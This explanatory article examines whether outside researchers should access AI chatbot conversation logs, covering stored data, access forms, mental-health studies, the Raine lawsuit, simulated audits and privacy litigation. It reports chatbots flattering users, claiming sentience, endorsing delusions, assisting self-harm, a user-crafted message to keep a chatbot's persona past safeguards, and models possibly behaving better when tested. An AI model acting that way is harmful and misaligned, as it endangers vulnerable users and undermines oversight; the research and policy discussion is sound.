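# Independent researcher access to AI chatbot conversation logs

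## What conversation logs are and who can read them now

AI chatbot conversation logs are records of what people write to a chatbot and what it answers. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar services keep these logs and use them to improve their models, look for abuse and fix faults. The question of independent researcher access is whether scientists who do not work for an AI company should be able to study the logs, which they can rarely see now. These scientists can test a chatbot by writing to it themselves, but they cannot learn this way how often real users meet a given failure, and they will not find failures that nobody thought to test for.

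Supporters of access argue that people outside the company should be able to examine a product with hundreds of millions of users. Opponents say that users who told a chatbot about an illness or a marriage did not expect a researcher to read it, and that the records would be valuable to a competitor. Much of the disagreement is about how much access, between full transcripts and nothing, would be both safe and useful.

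### What a chatbot company stores

A conversation log is the stored text of a user's messages and the chatbot's replies, with any attached files. It comes with metadata, which is information about the conversation rather than its text. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, lists the main kinds of metadata: the time, the version of the AI system, errors, refusals, breaches of the usage policy, and user actions such as asking for a new answer or flagging a bad one. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a law professor's comparison of five consumer chatbots, also counts voice recordings, stored "memories" about the user, and the scores that safety software gives a conversation.

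An invented case shows what each of these layers is useful for. A woman uploads a photograph of the label on her father's warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot replies that a normal dose is fine for a few days. This is wrong, because ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin. She writes that he is 81 and asks if the chatbot is certain. It repeats the advice, and she presses the thumbs-up button.

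The text alone shows the error. It also shows that the chatbot repeated the error after the user gave a further reason for caution, which a simple tally of wrong answers would miss. The photograph shows the dose, but also the name of the father, who has never used the service and has not agreed to anything. The metadata shows which model version gave the answer, that there was no refusal, and that the user liked the reply. A company that measured bad medical advice by counting thumbs-down clicks would therefore miss this conversation.

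The log is also linked to an account. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, along with the IP address, device identifiers and the device's general location. Anyone with access to that link knows who the woman is and can connect this conversation to all the others she hasn't deleted.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes memory, a newer feature, as a mechanism that lets a chatbot retain information from past conversations and recall it in later ones. The software developer Simon Willison, whom Schneier quotes in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, published a prompt that makes ChatGPT print its summary of a user, under headings for response preferences, past topics, "helpful user insights" and interaction metadata. About 65% of the ChatGPT memories Garimella analysed in *What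 does ChatGPT remember about you?* held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user likes to work. In the invented case, though, a memory might record that the user looks after an elderly parent in a particular town. Memories matter to researchers for technical as well as ethical reasons. They can shape replies, so the same question typed from a fresh account may get a different answer, and a transcript without the memory omits part of the model's input.

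None of the layers records whether the father took the tablets, or whether a pharmacist caught the mistake the next morning. A reader also can't be sure that the father existed, since the user might have been a nursing student testing the chatbot. Nicholas gives the example of a request for an email about an unpaid bill, which could be meant for a phishing scam or to avoid an awkward conversation with an acquaintance. Logs are therefore good evidence of what a chatbot did, but not of its effects. A study of actual harm would also need evidence such as follow-up interviews or medical records.

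Companies also delete some logs over time. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it and unlinked it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Christakis found that, as of February 2026, Google kept human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity. Christakis also found that Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its safety software had flagged them, and kept the scores behind those flags for up to seven. A researcher studying a flagged 2026 conversation in 2030 might therefore find its scores but not its text.

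### Four forms of access

"Access to the logs" can mean at least four different things. The differences matter because a company that provides any one of them can truthfully say it shares data with researchers.

A raw transcript is the unedited text of a conversation. A researcher with the warfarin transcript could check the advice against the dose on the label and see how the user pushed back, but would also see the father's name.

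A de-identified transcript is the same conversation with names and other direct identifiers removed, usually by software. Removing the father's name would still leave his age, his drug, his knee and perhaps his town, and a neighbour might recognise him from these. Christakis notes that unique facts and narrative detail can identify a person in context even after a company has detached the account. A stricter filter could remove those details too, but a pharmacologist needs the age and the drug to judge the answer.

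Per-conversation labels replace the text with a row of codes. A person or a language model reads each conversation and records, for example, its topic (such as medication), whether the chatbot refused, and whether the reply was accurate. Garimella coded memories this way, labelling each for sensitive subjects such as addiction or immigration status, for the risk that it could identify someone, and for whether the user had stated the fact or the system had inferred it. Researchers can use labels to count conversations, compare model versions and look for unusual combinations, but only for the attributes that somebody chose to record. If a language model does the labelling and makes the same mistake about ibuprofen as the chatbot, it will mark the reply as accurate, and nobody can detect the error without the text.

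Aggregate outputs, the form furthest removed from the conversation, are counts and category descriptions computed over many conversations, with no transcripts included. Anthropic produces them with Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, which uses a model to read the conversations and releases only grouped summaries and counts. According to Anthropic, the tool withholds any topic that falls below a minimum number of users or conversations, and the company's model Claude then checks the summaries for identifying details. The warfarin exchange would be counted as one conversation in a group described as something like "questions about over-the-counter painkillers". This protects the woman and her father well, but a reader of the summary could not tell that anything had gone wrong unless the analyst had asked the tool to look for wrong answers.

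### Who reads the logs today

According to its help page, OpenAI already lets authorised staff and outside service providers look at users' content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support a user has asked for or fix a fault in the product, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last. The company says that it logs all such access, and it asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Christakis points out that even when a user has opted out, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation. If the woman in the example had clicked thumbs-up on some bad advice, she would have released the whole exchange for training.

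Software scans far more conversations than people read. Automated classifiers, models that score text for signs of danger or misuse, check conversations as they happen. A conversation that triggers a classifier may go to a human reviewer. According to Christakis, Anthropic also condenses individual exchanges into summaries of whole accounts to catch patterns that no single conversation would show, such as an automated propaganda campaign.

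Users probably knew least about the paid contractors who read their conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. Part of the work was meant to make the chatbot flatter users less and stop presenting itself as human. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information beforehand but acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. One person who works with the prompts did not think users imagined "some contractor somewhere" analysing what they wrote.

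*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories, and that some of these summaries reveal the person's earlier uses of ChatGPT and a likely home location. The article also reports that OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, which OpenAI says can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users whose setting allows it and after removing account identifiers. Two ChatGPT users have since brought a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

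The contractors in effect receive a de-identified transcript, sometimes with a memory summary, so strangers already read some ChatGPT conversations. Outside scientists usually get nothing so detailed. The contractors' access doesn't by itself justify giving scientists the same, because contractors follow OpenAI's instructions and have a duty of confidentiality, while independent scientists choose their own questions and publish their findings.

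Administrators of a business account can also open its users' conversations, and government authorities and courts can obtain data by legal process. The New York Times sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations in its litigation with OpenAI. OpenAI attacked the demand in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

### The "use case information gap"

Researchers who study social media have never had all the data they wanted, but much of what people do there is public. Nicholas recalls children eating laundry detergent pods, which TikTok was thought to have encouraged. Hardly anyone could have predicted this, but journalists and researchers could see it happening and raise the alarm, and local health officials could respond. If a chatbot recommended something equally strange, it would do so in a private exchange with one person. Unless that person complained or posted a screenshot,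 only the company would have a record.

The public can see a little of how people use chatbots, because users discuss their projects on forums and some publish their chats through sharing tools. Before OpenAI released its early model GPT-2 in full, it searched public forums for discussion of harmful uses and found none. Nicholas doubts that such material is representative, since people on forums may describe what they hope to do with a chatbot rather than what they actually do.

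The policy debate about access largely starts from that CDT report. Nicholas described a "use case information gap" in which AI companies let outsiders probe their systems for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) but told them almost nothing about how people used the products. As of August 2024, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. Among five leading chatbots, only ChatGPT let users download their own conversations.

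After researchers showed that leading chatbots gave wrong information about voting in US elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections anywhere in the world. This may have kept many people from being misled, or it may mostly have turned away people with ordinary questions that Gemini would have answered correctly. Outside researchers couldn't tell which, because only Google had data on how many people asked Gemini about elections and what they asked.

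Nicholas proposed three remedies. Under data donation, users share their own chat histories through a tool the company provides, a file they download, or a browser extension that copies what appears on their screen. Users clearly consent, but those who volunteer may differ from those who do not. With transparency reports, the company analyses its own logs and publishes the results, ideally in answer to questions from outside experts. This poses little risk to privacy, but there is a considerable risk that the report turns into marketing. Even an honest company could not always tell from its logs why people asked a question. If the news reported that someone had fallen ill after following a chatbot's advice, a later rise in questions about the disease might come from patients, curious people, or people checking whether the chatbot still got it wrong.

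Direct access, in which the company opens its logs to researchers or runs their queries for them, avoids both the skewed sample and the company's choice of what to publish. It is also the most dangerous for users. Nicholas listed technical protections, including "clean rooms", which are monitored systems where outsiders run analyses without handling the raw data, and differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that one person's data barely changes a published result. Nobody was publicly known to have tried any of them on chatbot logs, and he left open whether they would be enough. Given that doubt, he recommended only pilots for direct access. He also wanted companies to build donation tools and publish usage figures, and lawmakers to protect researchers who collect donated data without a company's permission.

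Researchers have since built tools for donating chatbot histories, and Anthropic has run a pilot that used its logs to investigate questions from three outside groups. Anthropic believes these groups were the first external researchers to publish independent studies of an AI company's usage data. In Europe, access no longer depends only on companies' goodwill. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. That tier includes duties to give researchers data.

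## The case for letting outside scientists study real conversations

The main argument for access is that a chatbot can harm someone slowly, over many conversations, and almost nobody outside the company can see it happen. The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology design, made this argument in August 2026. It wrote that clinicians cannot study how AI affects people over weeks and months, independent experts cannot verify companies' safety claims about new models, and psychologists cannot investigate harms that nobody has named yet.

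A chatbot probably does little damage by agreeing once with a strange idea, but it may do a lot if it remembers the idea and agrees with it every evening for two months, even though no single reply looks alarming. There is some evidence that real cases take this long. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) coded 185 reports from people who said that a chatbot had harmed their mental health or that of someone close to them. In the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months.

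Supporters of access also doubt that companies will publish bad news about themselves. Some researchers already have data partnerships with AI companies, but according to the Center these are one-off arrangements that require inside contacts. The researchers have to trust that the data is complete, and they may hesitate to publish an unflattering result if their next dataset depends on the company's goodwill. Still, OpenAI has released estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, and it gave money and computing credits to the Stanford study described below, which is highly critical of chatbots. But a company that chooses what to measure and when to publish can stop publishing at any time, and outsiders can't tell whether its silence means there was nothing to report.

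Lawmakers are writing rules without knowing how common the harms are. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a California law that makes companion chatbots remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Nobody knows if such reminders work. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist who testified in favour of a similar law in Washington state, told Mills Rodrigo he wished the big companies would share more data to better inform such decisions. Restrictions can also do harm. In testimony to a US House subcommittee in November 2025, the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei cited a study in which 3% of students said an AI companion had helped stop their suicidal thoughts. A law that made chatbots refuse conversations about suicidal thoughts might protect some people but leave others without help, and lawmakers would need to know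 the size of each group to compare them.

Supporters want different kinds of access. In *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D*, Wei asked mostly for numbers, such as how often users raise suicide or psychosis and how the chatbot responds, along with de-identified logs of crises and a system for reporting adverse events. The Center wants transcripts at a minimum, and preferably a way to follow one anonymised user from session to session. *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a Stanford policy brief by four members of the Stanford-led team, proposes giving outside auditors access to the models, which is a much smaller request because it exposes no user's conversations.

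### Nineteen people's conversations

Jared Moore, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, and his colleagues sent chatbots simulated messages from people in distress. The chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts only about 80% of the time. According to Mills Rodrigo, Moore then decided that simulations weren't enough and that he needed to see actual people's conversations with chatbots.

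Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some answered a survey the team advertised between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. They supplied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person.

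The team read samples of the histories, noted recurring behaviour, and reduced an initial list of 53 codes to 28. Each code describes a behaviour found in a single message. The chatbot codes include flattering the user, claiming to be sentient, professing love, and discouraging or assisting self-harm. The user codes include expressing suicidal thoughts, endorsing a delusion and treating the chatbot as a person.

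There were too many messages to code by hand, so the team had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, score each one against the codes, with the three preceding messages as context. On a test sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, only slightly below the 0.61 among the human raters themselves. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had marked. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

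Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs, and in 37.5% they told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. It discouraged violent thoughts in only 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often it encouraged them, 17% and a third. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This could mean affection keeps people talking, or that people already absorbed in a conversation become affectionate.

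These percentages describe 19 people and shouldn't be applied to anyone else. All 19 showed delusional thinking because the team left out histories that contained no sign of it. About four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Few participants gave even their age, and the team had no diagnoses.

The study is more valuable for the sequences of events it uncovered, some of which a tester would be unlikely to invent. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into conversation after conversation, improving it each time, until the chatbot said that the message had caused "emergent behavior". A safety check that looked at one conversation at a time would have missed how this developed. Another participant began by writing fiction with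 the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A company could now test for either pattern only because somebody read the logs.

### The Raine lawsuit

A lawsuit has made parts of another user's chat history public. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and they sued OpenAI.

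In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. The lawyers also allege that the last image he uploaded received a self-harm risk score of 0%, after months of conversations about suicide. If they are right, the software was scoring each item separately and could not recognise what anyone who had read the history would have seen in the image.

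This is a plaintiffs' account, and the lawyers chose what to count and quote. The comparison of 1,275 mentions with 213 may be less damning than it sounds, because a reply that urged Adam to call a suicide hotline would presumably count as a mention, and chatbots tend to write longer messages than teenagers do. OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had not caused his death.

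Both sides' counts could be accurate. ChatGPT may have recommended help more than 100 times and also, as the complaint alleges, discouraged Adam from letting his family find out. To judge which mattered more, a psychiatrist with no stake in the case would have to read the exchanges in order. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers as an expert consultant, argues that such a reading should not require a death and a lawsuit. Its role in the case is a reason for caution about its view of who was to blame, but the evidence did come to light through a death and a lawsuit.

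### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Researchers cannot use 19 volunteers and a lawsuit to work out how many people are affected. They need a count across all users, which only the company can make. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has since passed 900 million weekly users. If the rates have stayed the same, that is about 1.35 million people in the first group and 630,000 in the second.

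OpenAI also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and by about 80% in conversations where users seemed too attached to the chatbot.

Outsiders could not check any of this. A proper check would start with random samples of the conversations that OpenAI's software had and had not flagged. Clinicians would read both samples without knowing which was which, to estimate how many flags were false and how many people the software had missed. OpenAI published neither sample and gave no error rates for the software, though it acknowledged that for something so rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

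OpenAI also used its own definitions. When it asked clinicians whether replies were acceptable, they agreed only 71–77% of the time, so a different panel might have reported a different improvement. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" and that later figures might not be comparable. If it announced next year that 0.10% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, nobody outside the company could tell whether fewer users were in danger or OpenAI had changed its definition.

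These figures are still the best available measure of the problem's scale, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them. But they don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In any population this large, some people will be suicidal in a given week, and many of them would have been suicidal without a chatbot.

### What researchers can learn without logs

A company that opposes access could reasonably reply that scientists can test chatbots themselves. The best example is SIM-VAIL, a simulated audit that Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. One AI model played a vulnerable user, a second responded as it would to a customer, and a third scored the replies for risk.

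They built 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression, psychosis and mania, with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which produced 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns (one user message and one reply each), or sooner if the chatbot failed.

Risky behaviour was widespread. It was worst with simulated users prone to psychosis or mania, and it increased as the conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and the next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.02.

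This approach has advantages over logs. Every chatbot faces the same users, so researchers can compare companies fairly, and nobody's privacy is at stake. Researchers can also run experiments. Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's behaviour was less risky for at least the next five turns. Scientists could not run this experiment on a real person in crisis or on a log of a past conversation.

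Simulated audits also keep finding new problems without using real conversation logs. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. Every chatbot recommended outside help to a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts, nearly always in its first reply. The scripted user then refused, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five product lines where the team could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner, which complicates the encouraging trend in SIM-VAIL.

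The first serious weakness of these tests is that simulated users may not behave like real ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how realistic the exchanges were, and they gave an average of 4.15 out of 5. But a set of believable conversations can still differ from the ones people actually have. The model playing the user had instructions to provoke a failure, so the results don't measure how often chatbots fail with ordinary users. Nepal and colleagues' scripted user refused help in the same words every time, whereas a real person might hesitate, change their mind or come back a week later. As the Center points out, researchers could only find out whether simulated users are realistic by comparing them with a large set of real logs.

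Part of this problem is that some real conversations run much longer than SIM-VAIL's ten turns. The median conversation in the Stanford study had only 14 messages, which would fit within that limit, but a few enormous conversations raised the average to over 80. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot use, describes conversations in which an AI confirmed a user's beliefs about surveillance and persecution for 30 to 50 exchanges or more. People in the Stanford study also had about 250 conversations each on average. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users had no stored memories from earlier conversations, because the researchers reached the models through the interface for software developers, not the consumer apps.

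The other weakness is that a model may detect a test and behave better than usual. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot detected that it was being audited. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model might change its behaviour without any sign in its text that it had detected the test. Logs of ordinary use avoid this problem because they involve no test.

Researchers can also combine simulations with data from real logs. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* describes an evaluation by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, that used more than 50,000 simulated conversations. To make the simulated users more lifelike, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but no transcripts. Transluce found that newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide openly, but that most would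 still help with a task such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. Sharing patterns instead of transcripts may be a sensible compromise, although Transluce had to rely on the companies to spot the patterns that mattered.

### Whether logs can show that a chatbot caused harm

A sceptic can object that even full transcripts don't show causation. All 19 people in the Stanford study reported harm, so the study had no comparison group of similar people who used a chatbot and stayed well. The logs also contain no health outcomes except those that users mentioned. A person may become deluded and then talk to a chatbot about it, just as people in earlier decades had delusions about radio and television. About a third of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed mentioned a previous mental illness.

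Conversation logs generally don't show what users do afterward, but some failures are clear from the chatbot's response alone. A chatbot that tells someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen, or helps a suicidal user plan an attempt, has failed regardless of what the person does next. Researchers can count such failures, and the company can fix them, without proving that anyone was harmed.

For delusions, the cause matters more. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposed that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's false beliefs. It supported this with 300 simulated conversations in which the user's paranoia and the chatbot's increased each other, but acknowledged that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in the chat histories of 19 real people, using data from the Stanford study.

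Mehta and colleagues' statistical model estimates how likely the next message is to endorse a delusion, given all the earlier ones. In the model, each delusional message makes later ones from both the user and the chatbot more likely. The model estimates how strong this effect is and how quickly it fades with each turn. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the data much worse. It should have fitted equally well if chatbots only echoed their users.

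Users' effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, halving in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started out much weaker but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longer, taking two and a half turns to halve. These times are short, but in an intense conversation the next delusional message comes before the effect of the last one has worn off, so the effects build up.

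Mehta and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove causation. One event can come before another without causing it. Suppose a man stops taking his antipsychotic medication in March. In April he starts hinting to a chatbot that he is being followed, its replies support the idea, and by May he is convinced. The chatbot's replies would predict his later messages very well, even if he would have relapsed anyway.

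Company logs could help here in a way that 19 donated histories cannot, because the logs include people who were not harmed and record which model each person used. Morrin and colleagues found that the harms in their reports began mostly between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The timing suggests a link, but ChatGPT was also gaining users, which would produce more reports even if the product had not changed. With the logs, a researcher could follow the same users before and after the update, and compare people who had memory on with people who had turned it off. If delusional messages rose only among those with memory on, user growth could not explain the rise.

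Linking conversations to other data would fill in much of what is still missing. If users agreed to have their medical records linked, researchers could see that the man in the example had stopped his medication in March. They could also see who had a diagnosis before using a chatbot and who later went to hospital, including people who never mentioned it in a chat. Regular questionnaires would pick up changes that people rarely report to a doctor, such as loneliness or poor sleep. With enough participants, researchers could compare people who had the same psychiatric history but received different replies. The comparison would still be imperfect, since people who are getting worse may seek out a chatbot that agrees with them. Linking the records would also make participants easier to identify.

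Randomised trials address that bias by assigning people to different kinds of chatbot use at random. Wei's testimony cites one such trial and a four-week study in which voice chats at first reduced loneliness, though this benefit shrank among heavier users. But no ethics board would let researchers assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, and an ordinary trial would probably be too small to detect them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be fewer than one person, on average, in a trial of 1,000. A study of something so rare would need hundreds of thousands of users, and so far only the companies hold conversations on that scale.

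## The privacy case against outside access

People use chatbots to get help with a rash, a debt or a marriage, and nobody asked them whether a researcher could read what they typed. Opponents of outside access argue that a good research question doesn't make up for this lack of consent. In their view, a stranger who reads a private conversation wrongs the person who wrote it, even if the stranger is careful and publishes nothing about that person, who never finds out.

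### What users expect

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 US ChatGPT users how sensitive they considered 14 kinds of personal information. Of these users, 82% rated chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Chats ranked above emails and social media posts, but below text messages and phone calls. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and about 27% their mental health. On average, they somewhat doubted that their chats would stay private, rating that statement 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

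People can doubt that their chatbot conversations are private and keep typing without agreeing to let others read them. A supporter of access could say that these people have accepted the risk, but someone who asks a chatbot about a lump at two in the morning may have no better option.

In an experiment within the survey, each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate each scenario was from 0 to 100. The team randomly varied seven details: who received the chats, in which country, for what purpose, which chats they were, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the chats were anonymised, and whether identifying information had been removed. Because the details varied independently, the team could use the 9,000 ratings to estimate how each detail affected the scores.

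The average rating was 37.6. Ratings were no higher for university researchers than for insurance companies, or for studying AI's risks to society than for personalising advertising. Only consent and the protection of identity made a detectable difference, and it was small. Collecting the data without telling users lowered the rating by about four points compared with asking them first, though telling them without asking scored almost as well as asking. Failing to remove identifying information lowered it by another two points. Even when a hospital had asked for consent and received only anonymised chats with identifying details removed, the estimated rating was about 41, and replacing the hospital with a university scientist changed it by roughly a point.

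This finding is bad news for academics who hope the public trusts them more than it trusts companies. But it may overstate the resistance. People who judge 30 nearly identical scenarios probably stop weighing the details, and none of the scenarios mentioned an ethics board or explained what the research might find. The ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so some users would presumably agree to share. That is a better argument for asking people individually than for keeping every log closed.

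Tran and colleagues based their scenarios on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that information should flow according to the norms under which people shared it. Describing a flow requires naming the type of information, its subject, sender and recipient, and the conditions on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or consent. If a patient tells her doctor that she drinks, the doctor may tell a specialist, but telling her employer would break the norm under which she shared it, even though the information is the same and just as accurate.

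Giving a chat to a researcher changes both the recipient and the conditions under which it is shared. The theory may explain why the same 300 people were fairly willing (63 out of 100) to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalize its answers. In that case, the text stays in the setting where they wrote it. The theory fits less well with the finding that the recipient made no difference. It also doesn't rule out every new recipient. Medical researchers have long used patient records under rules that patients and doctors broadly accept, but people have had only a few years to form norms about chatbots.

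### Logs that have already left their setting

The largest known disclosure of chatbot logs resulted from a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, in which The New York Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete (Wang, 2025). OpenAI says it has since restored users' control over deletion.

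The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI drew these from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. In its objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) said it had expected to search the sample and hand over only what was relevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million in de-identified form, citing a case in which Anthropic had produced a sample of five million. In December she extended the order to a group of authors who were also suing. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, ruling that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the logs. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’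 lawsuit* that it complied.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That brought the total to 108 million. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the parties would discuss the handover and its privacy protections in a confidential conference. In November 2026 Stein had not yet ruled on whether training on the articles was fair use, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

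Very few of these conversations are relevant to the lawsuit. The publishers' own expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% would be, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers distrust OpenAI's handling of the evidence and have asked the court to punish it for hiding and destroying some, as ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported. But even by their expert's higher estimate, more than 99.99% of the sample is irrelevant.

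OpenAI had offered a narrower method, in which it would search for chats containing strings of words that matched the articles, hand those over, and use automated labels to describe the rest. Opponents of research access can propose the same method for researchers. For example, a psychiatrist studying how ChatGPT answers suicidal users does not need to see chats about taxes. Searching works less well for finding failures that nobody has thought of, because researchers don't know what to search for.

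The court case is also an imperfect guide to what scientists would do. The logs went to the publishers' lawyers and technical consultants, under controls meant to stop them copying irrelevant material, and nobody published them. The case does show how a limited request can grow. OpenAI agreed to prepare a sample for searching, and within months it had to hand over the whole sample, then give it to a second group of plaintiffs, then produce another batch four times as large.

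Other chats became public through a feature that many users probably misunderstood. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes how a researcher found these shared conversations on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. Google had earlier listed shared ChatGPT conversations in its search results, and some of the conversations contained passport numbers and medical records, according to Tran and colleagues. These users had chosen to create a link, but someone who sends a link to her sister intends it for one reader. Deleting the chat later may not remove a copy that an archive has saved.

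Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. It argued that its privacy policy allowed it to transfer users' data to a buyer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy official and dozens of states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged appointing one but did not require it.

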